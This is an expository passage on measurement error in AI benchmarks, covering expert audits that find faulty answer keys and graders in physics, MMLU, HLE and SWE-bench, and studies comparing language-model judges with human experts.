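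Suppose one model gives the better reply 80% of the time. If voters always recognise the better reply, the model leads by about 240 rating points. If they recognise it in only 30% of comparisons and guess in the rest, the model wins 59% of votes and leads by about 60 points. As replies get better and the differences become harder for lay users to see, the ratings of new models will rise more slowly even if they improve at the same pace. Voters who favour long or confident replies could instead make ratings rise faster.

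People are also poor at predicting each other's votes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), human judges and Claude Sonnet predicted which of two replies a user had preferred, and they disagreed on about 40% of pairs. When they disagreed on nearly identical replies, the humans were right 42 times and Sonnet 25 times. In the other disagreements, Sonnet was right 75 times and the humans 28 times. The judges did not see the whole conversation, which probably made the task harder for both.

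### Treating disagreement as information

Some researchers hold that disagreement among raters shows how people really differ and is not mainly an error to remove. On this view, often called perspectivism, a good model should be able to predict the disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, for example, found in 2019 that people persistently disagree about whether one sentence implies another. A benchmark built on this view would test how well a model predicts the split in labels. If 70% of people call a comment angry and 30% call it sad, a model would get the best score by predicting those percentages, and the ceiling created by majority labels would disappear.

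For emotions, irony and offensiveness, the distribution of raters' labels is a better target than the majority label, but it needs many more raters. With three raters per comment, 37% of the comments that split people 70 to 30 would get unanimous labels, and a model would lose marks on those comments for predicting the split correctly. It would also gain marks for predicting annotators' mistakes.

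The approach works badly where raters differ in expertise. A model that perfectly predicted how crowd workers would judge translations would reproduce their mistakes. In TASTE, the disagreements over what makes research valuable may well be worth modelling, but experiments could settle many of the disagreements over how well a technique would work.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used experimental results in this way. Models designed a series of experiments on eight research problems, a separate coding agent ran them, and the score depended on how much computation a model needed to match the best human expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the experts (a multiplier of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This shows that models can beat experts at one part of research judgement when experimental results determine the score. It does not contradict the low scores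 on TASTE, because designing experiments on a given problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals.

Outcomes that depend on other researchers are less independent. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals that models wrote from the 2025 literature with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models took up similar problems and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. *IdeaTaste* concludes that these were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. That is plausible, but experts who share a field's habits might also undervalue a good idea that the field had not considered.

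## Expert audits of answers marked wrong

Re-examining a model's failures is the most direct way to find out how many are real. Auditors collect the answers a grader rejected and give each one to a specialist in the subject, who works through the problem and reaches one of three verdicts. A model error means the question and the key were sound and the model answered incorrectly. A grader error means the grader rejected an answer that agreed with the key. A benchmark error means the item was defective, because the key was wrong or the question left out something a solver needs.

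### Six physics benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues, a mostly Yale-based team, followed this design in their audit of six physics benchmarks, published in September 2026. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics take their problems from existing exercises and exams. Specialists wrote the questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt.

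On four of the benchmarks, the team ran GPT-5.6-Sol and sent reviewers only the 250 questions on which the benchmark's own grader had rejected every attempt. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the team did not have the original graders' verdicts on individual questions, so reviewers checked questions without this filter, 56 from CritPt and all 50 from CMT-Benchmark.

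| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 87 of 100 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 82 of 100 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 116 of 202 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 of 50 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
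| CritPt | 54 of 70 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |

Reviewers blamed the model for only 12 of the 250 rejections. On the three sets from public sources, 148 of 152 rejections were not model errors.

In one HLE-Physics question, an observer sees four distant stars, with every pair the same angle apart. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees different angles. The task is to find the second observer's value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4 and θ₃₄ is the angle between stars 3 and 4. The answer key gives −√2, which must be wrong because a cosine never exceeds 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2, about 0.59, and the grader rejected it. The reviewer found that the key's author had reached the correct formula but then made an arithmetic mistake.

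Some rejections on PRISM-Physics are harder to excuse. In a problem about a diver entering the water, the grader gave no credit even though the model's answers matched the key in every part except for trivial differences in notation, such as writing x(t) where the key had x.

These counts give a rough estimate of the false-reject rate r. On PHYBench, the matching program accepted answers to 44 questions, and reviewers found 40 more correct answers among those it rejected. If all the accepted answers were correct, the program rejected 40 of 84 correct answers, so r was about 48%. The same calculation gives 65% for PRISM-Physics, which also uses fixed rules, but only about 4% for HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, which use a language-model judge with an answer key.

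On PHYBench, r also differed between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5% before the audit, and both scored about 90% after it. The original 20-point gap probably had more to do with how the two models wrote their formulas than with how well they did the physics.

### Where the extra points came from

CMT-Benchmark offers the cleanest comparison because the team used the same grader and tools before and after the audit. They repaired 29 questions and dropped one, so GPT-5.6-Sol's 26-point rise comes almost entirely from corrected questions and answer keys.

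On HLE-Physics, reviewers dropped 86 of the 202 questions, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and repaired none. Deleting 86 questions on which a model scores zero would alone raise an average of 47.3% to 82.3%, which is more than the corrected score of 78.7%. So the whole gain could have come from shrinking the test. Dropping the questions is fair if they were defective, but nobody looked for defects among the 104 questions that the model had passed. If 20 of those were also flawed, and the model had received credit for them every time, dropping them too would lower its corrected score to about 74%.

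The selection may also favour GPT-5.6-Sol over its rivals, because its failures determined which questions reviewers examined. Its score on HLE-Physics rose by 31 points, compared with 29 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Scores on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics rose by 64 and 82 points. Most of the increase came from replacing the matching program with a language-model judge that could recognise equivalent formulas. Dropping questions could have added about 4 or 5 points on each.

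The CritPt gap has the most possible causes, because the two runs used different problems, graders, answer keys and tools. But GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed problems before anyone edited them, so 50 of the gap's 55 points were already present.

The 14 problems that nobody reviewed can't explain much of the difference between the two scores. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol had earned no credit on them in the original run, it would have scored about 40% on the other 56. If it failed all 14 under the new procedure, it would still score 66% on the full benchmark, twice the published figure.

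The remaining 42 or more points must come from some combination of the grader, the answer keys and the test conditions. GPT-5.6-Sol had tools in the audit's runs, which probably helped with numerical work. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools, yet its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% over the whole audit, repairs included. Tools are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although they may account for a good part of GPT-5.6-Sol's gain. Settling the question would require running the same answers through both graders, but CritPt's official answers are not public.

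The 82.6% also shows that some flawed questions can still be answered correctly. Reviewers found benchmark errors in 21 of the 56 problems, but GPT-5.6-Sol failed all four attempts on only 7 of the original versions. It must therefore have solved at least 14 of the flawed problems at least once in their original form, presumably by guessing the convention the writer had in mind.

### What the reviewers could have missed

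On four of the benchmarks, reviewers saw only rejected answers, so they could find correct answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked correct. The audit therefore can't show whether the graders were too harsh on balance. The gap between 13% and 94.6% on PRISM-Physics is too large for this limitation to reverse the conclusion there, but it matters more on HLE-Physics, where the gain depends on which questions the team dropped.

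Physics PhD students reviewed the 250 rejections, and they also saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case. Two of them reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (28.6%), which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of those 56 cases, both reviewers had cleared the model but disagreed on whether the item or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, one reviewer had blamed the model. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, model errors would make up at most 34 of the 250 rejections, or 14%. The shared AI review is a more difficult problem, because the reviewers may have agreed as a result of reading the same opinion.

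On CritPt, a single specialist reviewed each problem and wrote a new key, with AI tools allowed. If a specialist relied on a model and repeated its mistake, the new key would accept a wrong answer. Separate work at Anthropic, cited by Ansari and colleagues, gives the new keys some support. Experts there corrected 31 CritPt problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4%. The two teams used different question sets, judges and numbers of attempts, so the similarity of their scores could be partly luck, but it makes it less likely that one team's keys were simply too lenient.

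Ansari and colleagues also examined the 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still failed after the corrections, meaning that it gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. On one, all four attempts found the correct intermediate numbers (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals, although the question asked for the sum of the numbers. On others, the model applied a valid result to a case that the result did not cover.

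### Experts corrected by the model

Benchmarks with new questions and answers have the same problem. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, a benchmark released in October 2026. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI. To avoid disputes over equivalent formulas, the team supplied numerical values for the quantities in each problem, so most answers are numbers that a program can compare and that are hard to guess.

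GPT-6 Astra, with web search, solved 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions all matched the model's answers. The one remaining failure is debatable, since Chandra and colleagues say the problem's wording involves some play on terms.

As in the Yale-led audit, the experts rechecked the answers that disagreed with the key, knowing that a strong model had given them. False accepts are less of a concern here, though, because an expert and a model that separately reach the same long decimal are probably both right, unless they made the same mistake. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely.

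If five of the 50 answer keys had stayed wrong, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 88% instead of 98%. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 problems, would have lost about half as much if the five problems were typical.

An automated check after the runs also found two questions that did not fully specify a convention. Chandra and colleagues widened the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had used. They ran each agent only once on each version of the test, so a difference of two or three problems between agents means little. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both solved 46 problems without web search, and Opus 5.5 also solved 46 with it.

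### Answer keys outside physics

An audit that samples questions at random can catch both right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that roughly 6.5% of all the test's questions contain errors, but the rate varied widely between subjects and was 57% in virology. When they removed the faulty virology questions, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first in that subject.

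Three of the annotators checked the same questions in five of the worst subjects. Their kappa on whether a question contained an error was between 0.64 and 1.0, so they mostly agreed.

Most models did worse on the faulty questions, as expected. But in professional law and formal logic, some did at least as well on them as on the sound questions. Gema and colleagues suggest that a model that keeps agreeing with wrong keys may have memorised them. If so, the wrong keys produce false accepts and raise the model's score.

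Humanity's Last Exam has a much higher error rate. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside specialists, repeated attempts by several models, and a final ruling by in-house experts. They passed only 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not determine whether the other 689 were valid.

The headline numbers overstate how many questions had faults that could affect scores, because some revisions changed only the worked explanation, which graders never look at. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text questions whose wording or answer key changed, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full set of text questions. The ratio of the two gains implies that about a quarter of the text questions had a fault that could change a score. Every model Zhai and colleagues tested gained, most by 7 to 10 points on the full set.

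A question that every model gets wrong is not always faulty. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions that combine text and images. Human checks confirmed defects in only 27.8% of the 695 questions that every model got wrong, compared with 95% in the physics audit. The difference is probably because the models in *MMGist* made many more real mistakes. Even the best model scored only about 67% on the questions that the paper kept at the end.

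Yuan and colleagues also found inflated scores. They gave five models the questions without the pictures, and the models still answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D, a benchmark meant to test whether models can read diagrams. They removed 9,465 questions, two fifths of the total, because models could too often answer them from the text alone. The answer keys for these questions may be correct, but a right answer does not show that the model understood the image.

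### Software tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is the product of an audit. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers on each task. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one developer thought the tests might reject a valid solution. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks, and GPT-4o scored 33.2% on them, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

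Eighteen months later, the 500 tasks turned out to contain many faults that three developers per task had missed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests load a function named get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution with a differently named function fails.

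That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If no model could pass any of them, scores would be capped at about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so progress was slowing near the level where such a cap would slow it.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes that revealed a parameter the tests required but the task did not clearly ask for. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. Faulty tests were lowering the scores and memorised answers were raising them, so nobody can tell from the curve how much of the last six points came from better programming.

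OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

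Some of these faults inflate scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 of the 80 points must have come from broken ones. Models may have passed those with incomplete work or by guessing requirements that the task left out, and either could have made progress look faster than it was.

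### Cost and speed

Audits take a lot of skilled time. The 2024 check of SWE-bench took about 5,100 separate reviews, and the two later coding audits took at least 800 and 1,400 more. Physics has fewer qualified reviewers, and the team at Yale left 14 CritPt problems unchecked because it lacked people with the right expertise. One black hole problem in *TheoPhysEval* was based on an earlier paper, and a physicist who had co-written that paper needed about a day to adapt its calculation. GPT-6 Astra cost a little over $2 per problem on average, so producing a new answer is far cheaper than checking it by hand.

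Auditing only rejected answers takes less work than auditing all of them, and auditors have more reason to do it as models improve. UGPhysics had 22 rejected questions to review, and reviewing the accepted answers too would have added 78. When a model passes 95% of a test, there are 19 times as many accepted answers to check as rejected ones, so auditors are least likely to check the accepted answers, where any false accepts would be.

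New models also come out faster than auditors can finish their work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month as the Yale-led audit of GPT-5.6-Sol. The audit's corrected questions and answer keys remain useful, but its verdicts on GPT-5.6-Sol's rejected answers do not apply to a new model, which may write its answers differently and cause grading errors on other questions.

A corrected benchmark can remain useful for only a few months. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored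 62% on the old version. Less than three months after the update, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, so the benchmark can measure almost no further improvement there.

OpenAI argues that AI models now make it practical to inspect tests and failed attempts at a scale that used to be too expensive. In its own audit, however, the agents and the engineers differed most over tests that check too little, which inflate scores. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category, less than half the engineers' figure, so it was weakest at spotting these faults.

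Benchmark builders can also audit answers before publishing any scores. The mathematicians who contributed to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to write a full solution to each question, which in several cases exposed a mistake in their own answer. All the contributors could then see one another's questions and the models' replies, and a language model reviewed every submission for errors. Only the questions that no model had solved went back to the people who wrote them for a final check.

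## Experiments comparing language-model judges

A language-model judge receives a prompt containing the question, the model's answer and, if the benchmark has one, the reference answer or rubric. The prompt also gives grading instructions, such as to treat the reference answer as correct and ignore the working. The judge picks out the final answer, compares it with the reference, gives a reason and returns a verdict, which software turns into a score.

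A judge can make a mistake at any of these steps, and even one that follows its instructions perfectly will reject a correct answer if the reference answer is wrong.

Having two judges score the same answers shows how much the scores depend on the choice of judge, but not which one is right. Comparing each judge's verdicts with those of experts can show which is right, provided the experts agree with each other.

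### Two judges on the same olympiad answers

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems with short reference answers. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 (14.6%) and marked 247 (5.6%) as unfit for grading against an exact answer, mostly because they asked for a proof or an estimate or relied on an image. Removing those 247 left 4,181 problems in the cleaned test.

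Five leading models of the time answered the questions, and two judges graded the same answers. One was Omni-Judge, a small model that Omni-MATH's creators had trained to grade answers. The other was GPT-5 mini, a cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Omni-Judge minus GPT-5 mini, hardest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | +3.9 points |
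| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −12.0 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −9.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −6.7 points |

Kimi K2 Thinking led Gemini 3 Pro by 3.6 points when Omni-Judge was the judge, but trailed it by 3.1 points when GPT-5 mini was. The judges differed most on the hardest of the four difficulty tiers, though not always in the same direction.

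Two judges can give a model similar scores while disagreeing on many of its answers. GPT-5's two scores are only a point apart, but the judges disagreed on 338 of its answers, or 8%. These figures imply that GPT-5 mini alone accepted roughly 190 of these answers and Omni-Judge alone accepted roughly 150.

Two PhD-level mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 disagreements. Excluding cases where the dataset was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of 84 cases (96.4%), usually because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one problem about the height of a cone, the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6, and Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer of (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number.

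GPT-5 mini made few mistakes as a judge, mostly from following incorrect reference answers. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference listed four pairs, while GPT-5 correctly gave an infinite family that includes (9, 2), since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini followed the reference and rejected GPT-5's answer. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but its reasoning was flawed.

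Both judges also penalised replies that a problem lacked necessary information. For 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with an image, GPT-5 replied that it could not solve them without the missing figure. Manual checks confirmed that the text alone was insufficient, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Under this grading, a model can only gain by guessing instead of replying that the question is incomplete.

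The judges also often rejected good estimates. GPT-5 estimated one count at 143,498 when the true value was 130,348. That estimate would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's rules, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong.

### How much the title claims

The experiment shows that a weak judge can change a ranking, but it gives less support to the claim that benchmarks saturate when a model becomes smarter than its judge. Ballon and colleagues tested models from a single period, so they could not observe a trend. Omni-Judge's errors did not grow steadily with model ability either. They lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 6.5 points and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest scorer, by 4.4 points, but did not lower Kimi K2 Thinking's. The five models' scores even covered a slightly wider range under Omni-Judge than under GPT-5 mini.

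Although GPT-5 mini is smaller than GPT-5, it graded GPT-5's answers accurately in nearly all the disputed cases when it had an answer key. The important difference between the judges was how well they compared algebraic expressions. Omni-Judge was an old, specialised model by 2026, so its failures are weak evidence about the best judges available then.

Checking only disagreements also misses every mistake the two judges share. They agreed on about 3,840 of GPT-5's answers. If both were wrong on 3% of those, the mathematicians would have missed about 115 more errors. Shared errors are most likely where the reference answer is wrong, and the cleaning did not systematically check reference answers. Fourteen of the 100 disagreements came from dataset faults that remained after the cleaning.

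### Grading proofs

A proof has no single final answer to compare, so the judge has to follow the argument. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language-model judges with expert graders on proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. The experts, who spent more than 1,000 hours on the work, passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts failed.

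GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all the proofs, so if the experts were right, its false-reject rate must have been about 9%. With those error rates, each percentage point of true improvement adds only about half a point to the score. If a model improved from the experts' figure of 67.7% to 100%, its score from the judge would rise only from 74% to 91%. Most of the shortfall comes from the judge's leniency, which raises the earlier score.

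The judges were lenient in some subjects and harsh in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, the averages for DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were about 0.15 below the experts', probably because the judges penalized skipped steps that the experts accepted. The same judge can therefore raise or lower a benchmark's scores, depending on the benchmark's mix of subjects.

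Rewriting the instructions made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated at 0.69 with the experts' scores when it used a rubric based on general correctness, and at 0.67 when it used a stricter, course-specific one. But the experts had graded only with the first rubric, so the comparison doesn't show whether more detailed instructions could help a judge match experts who use the same instructions.

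Olympiad proofs are also difficult for judges. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to six problems, producing 48 flawed solutions. They tested 20 models as graders on a scale from 0 to 7. Two experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.76, and none of the models agreed with the experts that well. The set is small, and deliberately inserted errors may differ from the ones that models make.

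Language-model judges seem to agree more closely with experts when researchers average many grades. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares an automatic proof grader with experts on 840 solutions from 14 models. The grader's average score for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. The paper still recommends that humans check individual proofs. Averages matter more than individual verdicts for measuring trends, but a high correlation does not show that the slope is right, because a judge that halved every gap the experts found between models would still correlate perfectly with them.

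### Reports and professional tasks

Rubrics can make other open-ended work easier to judge by dividing the evaluation into smaller decisions. *MKA* (2026) covers professional tasks with mostly factual criteria, such as whether a calculated value falls within a tolerance. *PRBench* (2025) uses experts' criteria for professional reasoning, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses scores on business cases.

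Other judges choose between two complete pieces of work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested an automated grader built on GPT-5 against professionals from 44 occupations. The professionals compared unlabelled reports, spreadsheets and other work, and spent over an hour on each comparison, on average. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compares a GPT-5.5 judge with experts on AI-written research reports.

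| Source | What graders decided | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Whether work meets a factual criterion | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *PRBench* | Whether an answer meets a professional criterion | Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Score for a business case | Within ten percentage points | 40% | 46.7% |
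| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which professional's or model's work is better | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Which research report is better | Agreement | 68% | 58% |

Judges and experts agreed most on factual criteria. Even there, the judge disagreed with an expert 3.8% of the time, while two experts disagreed with each other 0.2% of the time. This matters for strong models, whose real failures may be almost as rare as the judge's errors.

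In the last three rows, the judge looks almost as reliable as an expert mainly because experts disagree with each other so often. Suppose one of the two pieces of work in each GDPval comparison is truly better and graders make mistakes independently. Two experts who agree 70.8% of the time would then each choose the better piece about 82% of the time, and the automated grader would choose it about 74% of the time. Both kinds of grader's mistakes pull measured win rates towards 50%. If a model's true win rate against professionals rose from 30% to 90%, the win rate measured by experts would rise from 37% to 76%, and the one measured by the automated grader would rise from 40% to 69%.

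A judge can also agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other just by siding with the majority. With the 70-to-30 split in the earlier example of angry and sad comments, such a judge would agree with an expert 70% of the time, and two experts would agree 58% of the time. Those rates are close to the 68% and 58% for research reports. The research-report comparison used only ten pairs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%, so it can't show that the judge is better than an expert.

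A judge that follows the majority may also hide a real dispute about what counts as good work. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded 15 Thai bar-exam answers. Where the grading rules were open to interpretation, two examiners read them one way and the third another. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range. A benchmark builder who chose the judge that agreed best with these examiners would adopt the majority's reading without deciding that it was right.

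Agreement among judges is even weaker evidence. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judges with three people on questions about culture. On answer quality, judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other, but this fell to 58% and 66% on two rubrics that were more subjective. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with each other more than they agreed with people.

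### Preference for their own answers

A judge might favour answers from the model it is built on, or from similar models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based grader agreed with experts less when grading work by capable OpenAI models than when grading work by other companies' models. They attributed this to models' tendency to favour their own responses. Strong work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, but that lowers agreement for every grader, so it does not explain why the mismatch was larger for OpenAI's models.

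A judge's preference for its own answers is hard to measure, because a judge that gives them high marks may have written better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the judge's marks for its own answers with trusted marks for the same answers. *UDA* (2025) instead compares each judge with other models acting as judges. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, the differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges marked their own answers lower than the other judges did. Comparing judges with each other can't distinguish a biased judge from one that is right when the others are wrong.

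Gonzalez and colleagues controlled for the experts' grades and each judge's overall strictness. The judges' remaining preference for models from their own company was between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is negligible. This is stronger evidence than the ArenaHard comparison, but it applies to proofs, where experts can point to specific errors.

A judge can favour similar models even if it does not favour their style. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges without an answer key, some judges significantly inflated the scores of models from the same company, which give more of the same wrong answers as the judge. Hiding the models' names would not fix this.

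### When a judge flattens a curve and when it steepens one

A judge flattens a trend if it is too lenient with early models or too strict with later ones. *GTBench* (2026) appears to show the first pattern. On graduate-level proofs about graphs (networks of points and links), experts passed 81% of GPT-5's answers and the judge passed 82%. Their pass rates were not this close for any other model. Experts passed none of Llama 3.3 70B's proofs, so any gap for that model means the judge was too lenient. The judge would then score the weak model too high and the strong one about right, understating the improvement between them.

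Judges may grade later models too strictly if those models find unusual solutions. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that a language model sometimes gave lower marks to students whose approach differed from the instructor's. On one late part of a problem, graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on 93% of submissions, while the model agreed with either group on only 33%. The submissions came from students, so the effect on AI trends is an inference.

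*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists reluctance to give top marks among several possible reasons why judges scored work lower than human raters did. The data could not distinguish this from other causes, such as reading the rubric too literally. If the reluctance is real, it would lower the best models' scores the most.

A judge that rewards style can steepen a measured trend. In the university proofs, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Typesetting alone could therefore explain only a small part of a trend. The distortion could be larger when developers train their models with a judge similar to the benchmark's, since training would then reward whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

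### Stronger judges and panels

Better judges can raise the ceiling on measured performance as models improve, especially when a reliable answer key exists. Changing from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini recovered 6.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, and the remaining limit came largely from errors in the dataset. Without a key, the gains are less certain. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open-weight judges matched frontier judges on pass-or-fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost, which suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge. Replacing the judge partway through a trend can also create a jump in scores unless evaluators regrade the old answers.

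Panels of several judges should help if their errors are independent. The usual way to measure independence converts the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one implies the other, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct label. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best judge on two other datasets.

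Kohli's test probably exaggerates how often judges make the same errors on questions with clear answers. Some of its sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a shared "error" on them may be a reasonable minority reading. But Hossain and colleagues found similarly correlated errors when judges chose the better of two responses. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each 91–93% accurate. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A majority vote of the three was 93.3% accurate. Adding weaker models to a panel of six frontier judges doubled its effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 91.5%.

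The voting rule also determines which errors remain. Suppose three judges each reject 5% of correct answers and accept 20% of wrong ones. If their errors were independent, requiring all three to accept would cut false accepts to 0.8% but raise false rejects to 14%. A majority rule would cut false accepts to 10% and false rejects to 0.7%. The unanimous rule suits weak models, whose answers are mostly wrong, but would cap the measured accuracy of strong ones at 86%. Correlated errors make both rules behave more like a single judge.

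MathArena, a project that evaluates models on mathematics, uses the lowest score from its model judges because its staff find judges too generous. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains how three frontier models graded proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The team first had a model rewrite each proof in a standard format, which should reduce the influence of style, and let the judges run code to check calculations. If the three scores were not close, each judge saw all three evaluations and graded again. In either case, the team took the lowest score.

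The team then reviewed every solution by hand. Small flaws in a rubric's wording often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human grades. The team did not test how much the panel improved on a single judge or whether it reduced self-preference, because that would have required much more human grading.

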